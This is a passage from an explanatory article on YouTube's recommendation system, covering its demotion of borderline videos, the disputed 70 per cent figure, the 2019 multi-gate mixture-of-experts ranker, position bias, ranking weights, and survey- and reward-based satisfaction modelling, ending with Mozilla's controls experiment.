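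There was better evidence that video makers adapt to what the system rewards, as the Reply Girls had shown years earlier. Chaslot told KQED that some people making conspiracy videos may not believe them. BuzzFeed News found a channel that had switched from posting only nail art to posting pirated cable news under inflammatory headlines. Its clips were among those the panel most often recommended after searches about the government shutdown, until YouTube removed the channel less than two days later. The owner had plainly worked out what the system rewarded, though in this case that was stolen news with a lurid title rather than anything more extreme.

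Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2017 Wojcicki proposed an overhaul of YouTube that might have unintentionally rewarded video makers who thrived on outrage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned it down.

### Warnings inside the company

Bloomberg's investigation also reported that staff had warned YouTube's leaders, who were too focused on viewing time to act. After the 2016 election, an employee told a meeting called by Wojcicki that extreme publishers such as Breitbart News and Infowars dominated the most popular election videos on the site. YouTube did not immediately change its policy. Lawyers advised employees outside moderation not to search for questionable videos on their own.

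In one of these accounts, a privacy engineer at Google suggested that YouTube stop recommending videos that came "close to the line" of its rules for removal, and YouTube refused. Engadget (2019) places this several years before YouTube promised to stop recommending conspiracy videos. If so, the company rejected an early version of a policy it later adopted and praised. A YouTube spokeswoman disputed Bloomberg's account, denying that Wojcicki was inattentive to these problems or that the company put engagement above everything else.

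### The demotions of 2015 and 2019

YouTube had overridden its ranking before. In 2011 it built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and in 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid videos it had noticed on people's homepages. Goodrow reports that watch time then rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, relative to when YouTube placed no limits on such videos. He doesn't say how the company made the comparison, but it presumably kept a group of users on the old recommendations, because YouTube's watch time was already growing by about 50 per cent a year, or nearly 9 per cent over two and a half months.

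This is probably the same policy that removed "World's Worst Parents" and at first reduced YouTube's watch time. The result partly supports both sides. As the critics said, a ranker that learns from the minutes watched after each click would have kept promoting tabloid videos. But YouTube did not need those videos to keep people on the site, and seems to have done slightly better without them. The same may not hold for political extremism, since a committed believer may be a more loyal viewer than someone who clicks on a tabloid video.

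In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect less than 1 per cent of the videos on the site and would begin gradually in the United States. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to their channels' subscribers.

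The demotion relies on the human evaluators and classifiers. Each assessed video gets about nine opinions, according to YouGov, and certified experts, such as doctors for medical claims, check critical subjects. YouTube combines the answers into a score, which the classifiers learn to predict. For news and information, evaluators also judge how authoritative a video is from the speaker's reputation and the expertise the subject demands, and the system promotes videos that score well. Goodrow says clicks, watch time, surveys and likes "can be overruled" in this way.

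By adding a separate classifier, YouTube effectively conceded that its satisfaction measures had not been enough. YouTube said it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Chaslot had predicted that extreme videos would do less well under such measures. Perhaps they did, but three years later enough of them still ranked highly for YouTube to build another system to demote them.

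### What fell by 70 per cent

YouTube reported the results in December 2019, in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. It had made more than 30 changes since January, according to the Japanese version of the post. US viewers were spending an average of 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

The 70 per cent figure is YouTube's own. The company did not release the data behind it, such as how much time people still spent on these videos, as the Washington Post noted in a report carried by the South China Morning Post. That report also described the figure as a fall in the total time Americans spent watching borderline videos. That is a much larger claim than YouTube's, which covered only viewing that came from recommendations of unfamiliar channels. If 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing came from those recommendations,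 and the other 60 from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, cutting the 40 hours by 70 per cent would remove 28 hours, so total borderline viewing would fall by 28 per cent.

The restriction to channels that a viewer doesn't subscribe to also leaves out the people critics worried about most, since someone who watches a conspiracy channel every day probably subscribes to it. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) points out that nobody had independently checked YouTube's claims against behavioural data, or properly explored what this restriction leaves out. YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline. If it uses the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the fall, any video the classifier misses is neither demoted nor counted.

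Even so, a fall of that size weakens part of YouTube's defence. If the demotion caused the fall, more than two-thirds of that viewing before 2019 came from the ranker recommending videos that YouTube later decided it should not recommend. Borderline videos may have done badly on average, but the ranker was still recommending them to people who would watch them.

YouTube kept using the 70 per cent figure to answer criticism. In February 2021 the Anti-Defamation League, an American anti-hate group, found that YouTube was much more likely to recommend extremist videos to people who had already watched some. According to the Mozilla Foundation, which kept a log of YouTube's replies to critics, a spokesman said that views of such videos from recommendations had dropped by over 70 per cent in the United States. A national drop of that size is consistent with the League's finding about a small group,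 because casual viewers could have stopped seeing these videos while the heaviest viewers went on as before.

Later that year Goodrow said that borderline viewing from recommendations was "significantly below 1%" of the total, and that the goal was less than 0.5 per cent of all views. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, half a per cent of watch time would be five million hours a day.

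### "Quality watch time"

While it was demoting borderline videos, YouTube was also reconsidering how it measured success. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, April 2019) reported that the company had introduced two internal measures over the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people looking at their phones. According to people familiar with the plans, the measures influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to video makers. But YouTube had not decided how to calculate quality watch time, and it declined to comment on either measure.

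If quality meant viewers' approval, extreme channels could score very well. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studied YouTube, gave Bergen and Shaw the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Most people who watch such a channel agree with it, so a satisfaction score records their agreement. Hostile groups can also distort the score downwards, as they did when they disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 in large numbers to protest against YouTube's policies.

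If quality meant accuracy, YouTube needed software that could recognise accurate videos. Reza Zadeh, whose company Matroid sold video-analysis software, said such programs could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied that it had happened. YouTube said it relied on people to make such judgements but would not say how many. Software for understanding video has improved greatly since then, so the obstacle Zadeh described is much smaller now, but the disagreement about what should count as quality was never a technical one.

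### The policy after 2019

YouTube had extended the demotion to every country where it operates by March 2021. In mid-2025 it still publicly described the policy, with the same goal of keeping views of borderline videos from unsubscribed recommendations below 0.5 per cent. It said that borderline content as a whole made up a fraction of 1 per cent of what people watched. YouTube does not appear to have announced an end to the policy since then, but there is no clear public confirmation of how it operates in 2026.

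The rules that define "borderline" have meanwhile changed. In June 2025, *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform* (Fielding, 2025) described training materials that told moderators to leave up some videos even if as much as half of the content broke YouTube's rules. In December, YouTube spelled out wider exceptions for educational, artistic and public-interest videos, including in its policies on hate speech and misinformation (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). These changes concern removal, and the demotion may not have changed. But when the rules change, the same percentage can describe a different set of videos.

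## YouTube's multitask ranking model of 2019

In 2019, the year YouTube began its wider demotion of borderline videos, its engineers described a ranker that predicted viewers' approval as well as their viewing time. They presented the paper, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, in Copenhagen that September. The 2016 model had combined clicks and minutes watched in a single head, while the new one had a separate head for each response, including clicks, time spent, likes, dismissals and ratings. A combination function multiplied the predictions to score each candidate video.

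Zhao and colleagues spend most of the paper on two technical obstacles. Their objectives competed with one another, and an earlier ranker had shaped the logs they had to learn from. They describe the combination function in only two sentences, although it sets how many extra minutes of viewing can make up for a worse rating.

### Inputs and losses

The model's inputs include each candidate video's title, description, thumbnail and audio, as well as the viewer's demographics and context. It also learns an embedding for each video, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for videos that attract similar viewers. A few videos get most of the viewing, so the model has little data for learning the embeddings of the rest. The data are noisy even for popular videos. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same person may click a suggestion one time and ignore it another because of some circumstance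 the system doesn't record.

The model scores each candidate separately, a method the team chose because it requires less computation. Comparing candidates with one another could make the panel more varied, but 300 candidates form 44,850 pairs, and the panel has to appear immediately.

Training needs a measure of error, or loss, for each task. For yes-or-no responses, such as a click or a like, the team used cross-entropy. If the model predicts a click with probability p, the loss is −log p when the viewer clicks and −log(1 − p) when they don't. With a prediction of 10 per cent, the loss is 2.30 if the viewer clicks and 0.11 if they don't, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The 2016 model used the same loss with watch-time weights added.

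For quantities, such as time spent or a rating, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the model predicts six minutes and the viewer watches for ten, the loss is 16. Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared loss, so these heads learn to estimate the average time or rating among viewings with similar input features.

Losses of 0.11 and 16 are on very different scales. A multitask model normally trains on a weighted sum of its losses, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and the weights can keep one task from dominating the others. These loss weights affect how accurately the model predicts each response, while separate weights in the combination function set how much each prediction counts in the ranking.

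### When tasks share a layer

A shared-bottom model predicts several things at once with the least computation. Its lower layers process the input once for all tasks, and each task then has its own small network, called a tower, on top. Sharing the lower layers can also help a task with few examples. YouTube has far more clicks than survey ratings to learn from, and much of what the lower layers learn about viewers and videos from clicks is also useful for predicting ratings.

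Sharing layers can also do harm. After each batch of training examples, each task adjusts the numbers in the shared layers to reduce its own loss. These adjustments mostly agree if two tasks depend on much the same things, but otherwise they partly cancel out, or the task with more data determines most of the change.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used artificial data to demonstrate the problem in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*. They generated pairs of prediction tasks, controlled how closely the tasks in each pair were related, and trained the same shared-bottom network on each pair. Averaged over 200 runs, the network's error grew as the tasks became less related. Its best runs were about as good as those of more elaborate networks, so it could learn both tasks, but training often produced a worse solution.

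### Experts and gates

YouTube adopted this work's remedy, the Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts layer. It replaces a shared layer with several smaller networks, called experts, that process the same input in parallel. Each task has its own gate, which sets how much each expert contributes to that task. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, so if they specialise, it is because different gates rely on different experts.

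For task k, the layer calculates:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ gₖᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here x is the output of the layer below, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gₖᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate for task k gives to that expert. The weighted sum of the expert outputs, fₖ(x), goes into the task's own tower, hₖ, which produces the prediction yₖ = hₖ(fₖ(x)).

To find the weights, the gate multiplies x by a table of learned numbers. This yields one raw value, aₖᵢ, for each expert. A function called softmax then turns the raw values into positive weights that add up to 1:

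gₖᵢ(x) = exp(aₖᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aₖⱼ)

Suppose three experts output 2, −1 and 4 for one viewer and one video. (In reality, each outputs a long list of numbers.) If the click gate has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the click tower receives 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3. If the rating gate has weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, the rating tower receives 0.1 − 0.15 + 3.2 = 3.15. Because the click gate gives the third expert a weight of only 0.1, errors in predicting clicks barely change that expert during training, so it can adapt to predicting ratings.

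Separate gates are essential to this. Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which all tasks shared one gate. It performed as well as the version with separate gates when the two tasks were identical. As the tasks became less related, the shared-gate version got clearly worse, while the version with separate gates declined only slightly.

The advantage was small but also appeared in real data. Ma and colleagues trained networks on American census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether they had never married, two facts that are only weakly correlated. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For income, the average AUC was 0.9359 for the network with experts and separate gates, 0.9337 for a network trained on income alone and 0.9295 for a shared-bottom network,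 so sharing everything gave worse predictions than sharing nothing. Another design scored slightly higher, at 0.9361, but it would have doubled the time needed to serve recommendations at Google.

Zhao and colleagues also limited computation by placing the experts above one ordinary shared layer. The raw input is much wider than that layer's output, and every expert would otherwise have had to process all of it.

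The team found that, in the trained gates, some engagement tasks shared several experts with other engagement tasks, while the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a small subset. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an earlier system and attributed it to the scarcity of satisfaction data, which led the gate to concentrate on a single expert. The pattern therefore may not show that the network had learned to distinguish watching a video from approving of it.

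The gates were also unstable when Zhao and colleagues spread training over many machines. There was a 20 per cent chance that a gate would collapse, giving almost all the experts a weight of zero, which made predictions worse for the tasks that used it. No gate collapsed once the team added dropout, which set each expert's weight to zero with a probability of 10 per cent during training and rescaled the others to add up to 1. A gate that depends on one expert does badly whenever that expert is missing, so training with dropout favours gates that use several.

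Training could also fail in ways other than gate collapse. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues (2023) studied a ranker that YouTube used in production, and referred readers to the 2019 paper for its details. Its training sometimes broke down completely, leaving it no better than random guessing. Adding a task, such as predicting another satisfaction signal, could be enough to trigger this. Bad predictions on one task send large corrections into the shared layers, which disrupts the other tasks, and their errors then make the problem worse. Tang and colleagues greatly reduced the risk by limiting the size of each training step more strictly.

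### The live tests

Zhao and colleagues compared four models in A/B tests on YouTube. They used the number of multiplications in each model to measure how much computation it needs. The engagement measure reflects the time people spent watching recommended videos, and the satisfaction measure reflects their survey ratings. The changes are relative to the smaller shared-bottom model.

| Model | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
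|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-bottom, smaller | 3.7 million | – | – |
| Shared-bottom, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The fairest comparison is between models that use the same amount of computation. The eight-expert model raised engagement by about 0.35 percentage points and satisfaction by about 1.2 over the larger shared-bottom model. About three-fifths of the headline gain in satisfaction therefore came from the bigger model size, and most of the gain in engagement came from the experts.

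The paper calls the improvements significant but gives no confidence intervals or test lengths, and it does not define the satisfaction measure exactly. A rise of 3 per cent could mean that the average rating went from 4.00 to 4.12 stars, or that the number of five-star answers rose by 3 per cent. It is also unclear whether the team used the same weights in the combination function for all four models. Changing those weights can raise one measure while lowering the other, but it is less likely to explain a rise in both.

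Ma and colleagues had earlier tested whether predicting satisfaction helps at all. They ran the test on an unnamed Google service that suggested what to consume next. One ranker learned to predict only an engagement response. Another, with a shared bottom, also learned to predict a satisfaction response. Adding the second task raised satisfaction by 19.72 per cent and lowered engagement by 0.22 per cent. Replacing the shared bottom with experts then raised satisfaction by a further 2.65 per cent and engagement by 0.25 per cent.

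On this evidence, the choice of what to predict mattered about seven times as much for satisfaction as the new architecture did. The satisfaction measure started from a much lower value than the engagement measure, so its rise of a fifth may be modest in absolute terms. Even so, satisfaction rose while engagement fell slightly, which is hard to reconcile with Goodrow's claim in the bow-tie argument that people who watch for longer are by definition happier.

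Zhao and colleagues relied especially on live tests because the results often disagreed with those measured on past data. A model can get better at predicting responses to the videos that the old ranker chose without getting better at choosing videos itself. The team concluded that simpler models were preferable because their gains were more likely to carry over to live use. A complicated model can also take so long to produce its list that viewers become less satisfied, however good the list is.

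### Position bias

Zhao and colleagues found that click rates fell over the first nine positions in the panel. Part of the fall comes from position bias, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top, and part comes from the ranker putting its better suggestions there.

To separate the two effects, the team added a small side tower to the main network. The main network calculates a number u from the viewer, the context and the candidate. The side tower calculates a number b from the position in which the video appeared and the type of device, since the bias differs between devices. The model adds the two together and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula as in the 2016 model:

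P(click) = 1/(1 + e^−(u + b))

Suppose u, which describes a video's appeal to a certain viewer, is −3. If b is +1 for the top position on a phone, the model predicts a click rate of 11.9 per cent. If b is −0.5 for the eighth position, the predicted rate is 2.9 per cent. The difference in b accounts for the difference in clicks, so training does not need to change u.

Live candidates do not have positions yet when the system ranks them, so the model treats the position as missing for all of them. Its training included such cases because the team hid the position in 10 per cent of the examples, mainly to stop the model from relying on it too heavily. If b is 0 when the position is missing, the video in the example gets a predicted click rate of 4.7 per cent. Every candidate on a given device receives the same b, so only u affects which has the highest predicted click rate.

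The side tower raised engagement by 0.24 per cent in a live test. The team also tried two alternatives. One, common in the industry, fed the position into the main network as an ordinary input and lowered engagement by 0.07 per cent. The other trained the network so that its predictions revealed as little as possible about position, and raised engagement by only 0.01 per cent. This method may remove too much, because good suggestions appear near the top more often, so some of the information that predicts a video's position also predicts its quality.

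For these tests, the paper reports engagement but not satisfaction, so increased engagement is the side tower's only published benefit. The MIT Technology Review headline *YouTube is experimenting with ways to make its algorithm even more addictive* is still harsh about the paper as a whole, whose largest published gain was in survey ratings.

Once the side tower has absorbed the bias, the main network learns the tendency to click on a video regardless of where it appears. Zhao and colleagues call this "user utility", which overstates it, because a misleading thumbnail attracts clicks in every position and so its effect stays in the main network. Elsewhere they identify the misalignment between implicit feedback (what people do, as opposed to what they say) and true utility as a critical problem for rankers of this kind.

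#### Can training separate appeal from position?

If one video always appears first and gets a click from 10 per cent of viewers, while another always appears second and gets a click from 5 per cent, we can't tell from the log whether the first video is better or the first position attracts more clicks. More data of the same kind would not help. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that models of this type can separate the two explanations only if the same items, or items with similar features, sometimes appear in different positions. YouTube probably meets this condition, because a video that ranks first for one viewer may rank eighth for a similar viewer.

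Even when this condition is met, a model's estimates of position bias will be wrong if its predictions are systematically wrong and the errors are related to where the old ranker placed each item. Hager and colleagues give the example of an old ranker that followed business rules that the new model's inputs do not capture. YouTube's demotions could have had this effect if they pushed some very clickable videos down the panel for reasons missing from the new model's inputs. The low positions would then have earned more clicks than the model predicted, and it would have underestimated how much position matters.

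Evidence from other services is mixed. *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) corrected for the tendency of good items to appear in good positions, and clicks rose significantly in a four-week live test on a web store. But *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) found that two such corrections made rankings worse on records from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The basic side tower gave a small improvement over having none, as it had at YouTube.

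No version of the method can correct for videos that the old ranker never showed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their logs contain other biases, some unknown, and leave these to future research.

### The combination function

Zhao and colleagues describe the combination function as a "weighted multiplication", with weights they tuned by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They do not give the formula, but the weights are almost certainly exponents, because multiplying a prediction by a fixed number would scale every candidate's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

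*Beyond Relevance* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for the search engine of Kuaishou, the short-video app. The formula adds 1 to each prediction, raises the result to a chosen power, and multiplies the results together. Adding 1 greatly reduces the effect of rare responses, such as likes, even before anyone sets the weights. If one video has a 4 per cent chance of a like and another has 2 per cent, multiplying by the raw predictions would double the first video's score relative to the second's. Multiplying by 1.04 and 1.02 gives it an advantage of only about 2 per cent.

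An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose the score is:

score = click × minutes × rating^w

Here "click" is the predicted chance of a click, "minutes" is the predicted viewing time after a click, and "rating" is the predicted survey rating from one to five stars. The weight w sets how much the rating counts. The other two weights are 1.

People are more likely to click on video A than video B (a 12 per cent chance against 8 per cent) and will watch it for slightly longer (six minutes against five), but they rate it much lower (2.8 against 4.4).

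| Weight on rating (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | A |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.76 | A |
| 1.30 | 2.75 | 2.75 | tie |
| 2 | 5.64 | 7.74 | B |

Every row uses the same predictions. When w is 0, ratings do not count and the score is the expected watch time per impression, as in 2016. When w is 1, the score includes satisfaction, but A still ranks higher. The two videos tie when w is about 1.30, and B ranks higher above that.

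A's expected viewing time is 1.8 times B's (0.72 minutes against 0.40), and B's rating is about 1.57 times A's. The two videos tie when 1.57 raised to the power w equals 1.8, and B wins when it is greater. The weight therefore determines how much expected viewing time a higher rating can make up for. When w is 1, a rating that is 10 per cent higher makes up for a loss of about 9 per cent in expected viewing time, and when w is 2, it makes up for about 17 per cent.

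A more accurate model would give better estimates of the minutes and the ratings, but YouTube would still have to judge how many minutes a better rating is worth, based on what it thinks the service is for. Someone who thinks people should decide for themselves what to watch might set w, the weight on ratings, low and trust their behaviour, while someone who thinks people often watch things they regret would set it higher.

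A/B tests can inform the choice but not settle it. Some settings may improve both engagement and satisfaction, and almost everyone would accept those. Once those gains have been made, one measure can rise only if the other falls. If a test showed that a higher w raised survey ratings by 1 per cent and cut watch time by 0.3 per cent, someone would still have to decide whether to launch the change. Zhao and colleagues do not say who made such decisions at YouTube, or how much watch time the company was willing to lose.

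"Recommending What Video to Watch Next" doesn't give the weights or the full list of tasks, though it names clicks, watches, likes, dismissals and ratings as examples. A reader cannot tell how many other responses the model predicted, how strongly a dismissal counted against a video, or whether the survey ratings had much influence.

To judge how much satisfaction counted, an outsider would need to know how widely the predictions varied as well as the weights. Suppose the predicted ratings for nearly all candidates lie between 3.8 and 4.4, which is plausible because a model trained on squared loss predicts averages. With w at 1, ratings and minutes would have equal weights in the formula, but the difference between the best and worst ratings in that range would change a video's score by only 16 per cent. Expected viewing time might differ by a factor of ten, in which case watch time would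 decide almost the whole ranking.

Multiplying separate predictions also loses information about which responses occur together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the chance of a click is 20 per cent and the chance of a save is 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of both, but the true figure is 5 per cent because people who click are more likely to save.

The same problem can affect watch time and ratings. Suppose half of a video's viewers watch for ten minutes and give it five stars, while the other half leave after two minutes and give it one star. The averages are six minutes and three stars. Now suppose everyone who starts another video watches for six minutes and gives it three stars. Unless the model can predict which viewers will love the first video, it will give both videos the same score, even though only the first has viewers who loved it.

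Wu and colleagues report that YouTube later replaced hand-tuning of the weights with an automated search, and then with a learned ranking function. The 2019 design's approach to prediction has lasted longer. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described a large model that predicts clicks, saves and dismissals as separate tasks, and cited the 2016 and 2019 papers for the main decisions behind it.

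## Training the ranker on surveys and viewer controls

The 2019 ranker predicted survey ratings alongside clicks and minutes watched, but viewers rate only a tiny fraction of what they watch. To rank videos by satisfaction, YouTube has to use the few survey answers it gets to estimate how nearly everyone else would have answered. Its other source of stated opinion is the buttons that let viewers reject a video.

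### Valued watch time

When a viewer rates a video in a survey, YouTube counts the time spent on it as valued watch time only if the rating is four or five stars. Suppose someone watches a 12-minute bicycle-repair tutorial and gives it five stars, then spends 40 minutes on celebrity gossip and gives it three. Their watch time is 52 minutes, but their valued watch time is 12. YouTube also asks viewers why they gave a high or low rating, for instance whether they found the video inspirational or meaningful.

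A model trained on survey answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the videos they watched. YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with some answers kept out of training. But those answers also come from people who respond to surveys, so the test is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for people who never do.

YouTube does not publish the results of this check. The best public indication of how well such models work comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual items, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers. One unnamed platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions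 account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. Predictions this weak can still improve a ranking on average across billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to how one person felt about one video.

Behaviour is a poor substitute for survey responses. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million survey responses from a large, unnamed commercial service. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

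Ratings also depend on the question. Workshop participants said they struggled to get answers other than four or five on five-point scales. If viewers gave four or five stars to 90 of every 100 minutes they watched, valued watch time would differ little from watch time. A 2018 YouTube survey dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so four of the five options were praise.

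YouTube still uses surveys. In an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, listed surveys, likes and dislikes as signals of satisfaction.

### The people who don't answer

About 2 per cent of the surveys Google shows get a response. Even a very short survey may not have a higher response rate. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service that asked only one question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and fewer than 2 per cent of people clicked on it.

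The people who answer surveys are not a random sample of the audience. If they were, 2 per cent of a huge audience would be plenty for estimating an average. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that response rates were higher where ratings were higher, so a model trained on the raw answers learns mostly from satisfied people.

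Their correction, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If P is the estimated probability that a certain viewer will answer a survey about a certain item, the training loss becomes:

loss = Σ (1/P) × (error in the predicted rating)

The sum covers only the surveys that people answered. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 fans and 1,000 casual viewers. Four per cent of the fans answer, giving 4.8 stars on average, and 1 per cent of the casual viewers answer, giving 3 stars on average. The 40 answers from fans and 10 from casual viewers have an average of 4.44. Weighting each fan's answer by 1/0.04, or 25, and each casual viewer's by 1/0.01, or 100, makes the two groups count equally. The average falls to 3.9, which is correct if those who answered are typical of their group.

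The team estimated P with a second head on the same network, trained on all the surveys shown, including ignored ones. Because 98 per cent of these examples were non-responses, they discarded enough non-responses to make the two outcomes equally common, then rescaled the predictions to match the true rate. They also limited the weights to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates, since an answer with a P of 0.1 per cent would otherwise count as much as 40 answers from fans. This makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias, because about half of the predictions fall outside those percentiles.

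In a live test, ranking with the corrected predictions significantly reduced what the paper calls non-satisfying engagement. This engagement fell most among groups of users with low survey response rates, as the theory predicts, and rose slightly in the group with the highest rate. The paper gives no overall figure for the reduction and does not explain how it measured dissatisfaction among people who rarely answer surveys.

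A more basic limit is that the correction can adjust only for differences that the model's inputs capture. Suppose 1,000 viewers have identical inputs. Half are satisfied and answer 3 per cent of the time, and half are dissatisfied and answer 1 per cent of the time. The model gives them all the same P of 2 per cent, so their answers all get the same weight. Even after weighting, satisfied viewers supply three-quarters of the answers, although they are only half of the group.

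*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that non-response can also distort an A/B test, even though the service assigns users at random. Suppose that under the old ranker, 100 keen viewers give five stars and 100 lukewarm ones give three, for an average of 4.0. If the new ranker leads 50 more keen viewers to answer, the average rises to 4.2 even though nobody likes the videos any better.

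### Adding satisfaction to the reward

The 2019 ranker predicts responses to one recommendation at a time, and a separate formula turns the predictions into a ranking. A reinforcement-learning recommender instead learns a policy, which gives the probability of recommending each item in a given situation. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible over a series of recommendations. The total reward that follows the recommendation at step t is:

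Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Because the logs come from an older policy, training also weights each example by the ratio of the new policy's probability of making that recommendation to the old policy's.

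A policy rewarded only for engagement will learn only to increase engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore multiplied the engagement reward by a prediction of satisfaction, a method they first presented in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021). An extra head on the policy network makes this prediction by estimating the probability of a four- or five-star rating. They used predictions because survey answers are thousands of times rarer than engagement signals.

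The extra head uses what the policy's shared layers have learned about users and items, but the team stopped the head's errors from altering those layers. They also trained the policy on engagement alone until the head was making reasonable predictions. Most survey answers were positive, so the head could have done well by always predicting satisfaction. To prevent this, the team gave ratings of one to three stars several times as much weight as higher ratings. When they tested the inputs separately, an item's identity predicted satisfaction better than the time someone had spent on it did.

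The results depended on how the prediction was used in the reward. Suppose one video would get 20 minutes of viewing with a 0.6 probability of satisfaction, and another would get 10 minutes with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying minutes by probability gives rewards of 12 and 9, so the policy still favours the longer, less satisfying viewing. In live use, this version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The team got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75, which changes the rewards in this example to 0 and 9.

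The test of the method ran for over a month on one of the service's candidate generators, so an unchanged ranker still determined what people saw. The baseline was the same kind of policy trained on engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
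| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The top two rows rely on satisfaction predictions from a separate model, whose inputs and design differ from those of the model in the reward. If it also learned from survey answers, both models could have the same response bias. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because the satisfaction head was not trained on any of them. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell.

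The paper does not report the effect on total engagement. If the first two categories cover all engagement, the gain in satisfied engagement outweighed the loss of unsatisfying engagement only if satisfied engagement initially made up more than about 80 per cent of the total.

### Dislikes and "Not interested"

Any viewer can use the dislike and "Not interested" buttons, whereas a survey reaches only the people a service chooses to ask, but the viewers who use the buttons are self-selected. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following an account, although one platform increased participation as much as tenfold through steps such as making its controls easier to find. People can also abuse the buttons, for example by organising a group to report an opponent's posts, so some platforms limit how much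 these signals count.

Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. But when it added a dislike-prediction model to its ranking, its survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10 per cent less common.

Viewers can also use buttons to correct what their watching implies. People told Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that they sometimes watched videos they did not want recommended again, because the videos were guilty pleasures or clickbait, or they had clicked by accident. A ranker that learns from watch time counts those views as signs of interest in similar videos.

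For Mozilla's 2021 *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended most of these videos, according to Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen*. The volunteers were self-selected, and the extension worked only in desktop browsers, although mobile devices accounted for more than 70 per cent of time spent on YouTube. The reports show what this group regretted, but not whether using YouTube's viewer controls would have helped.

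### Mozilla's test of the controls

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* tested YouTube's viewer controls in a randomised experiment, using an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part, and Mozilla randomly assigned each to one of six groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal in each of four groups: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, so that Mozilla could see how often people used YouTube's own controls.

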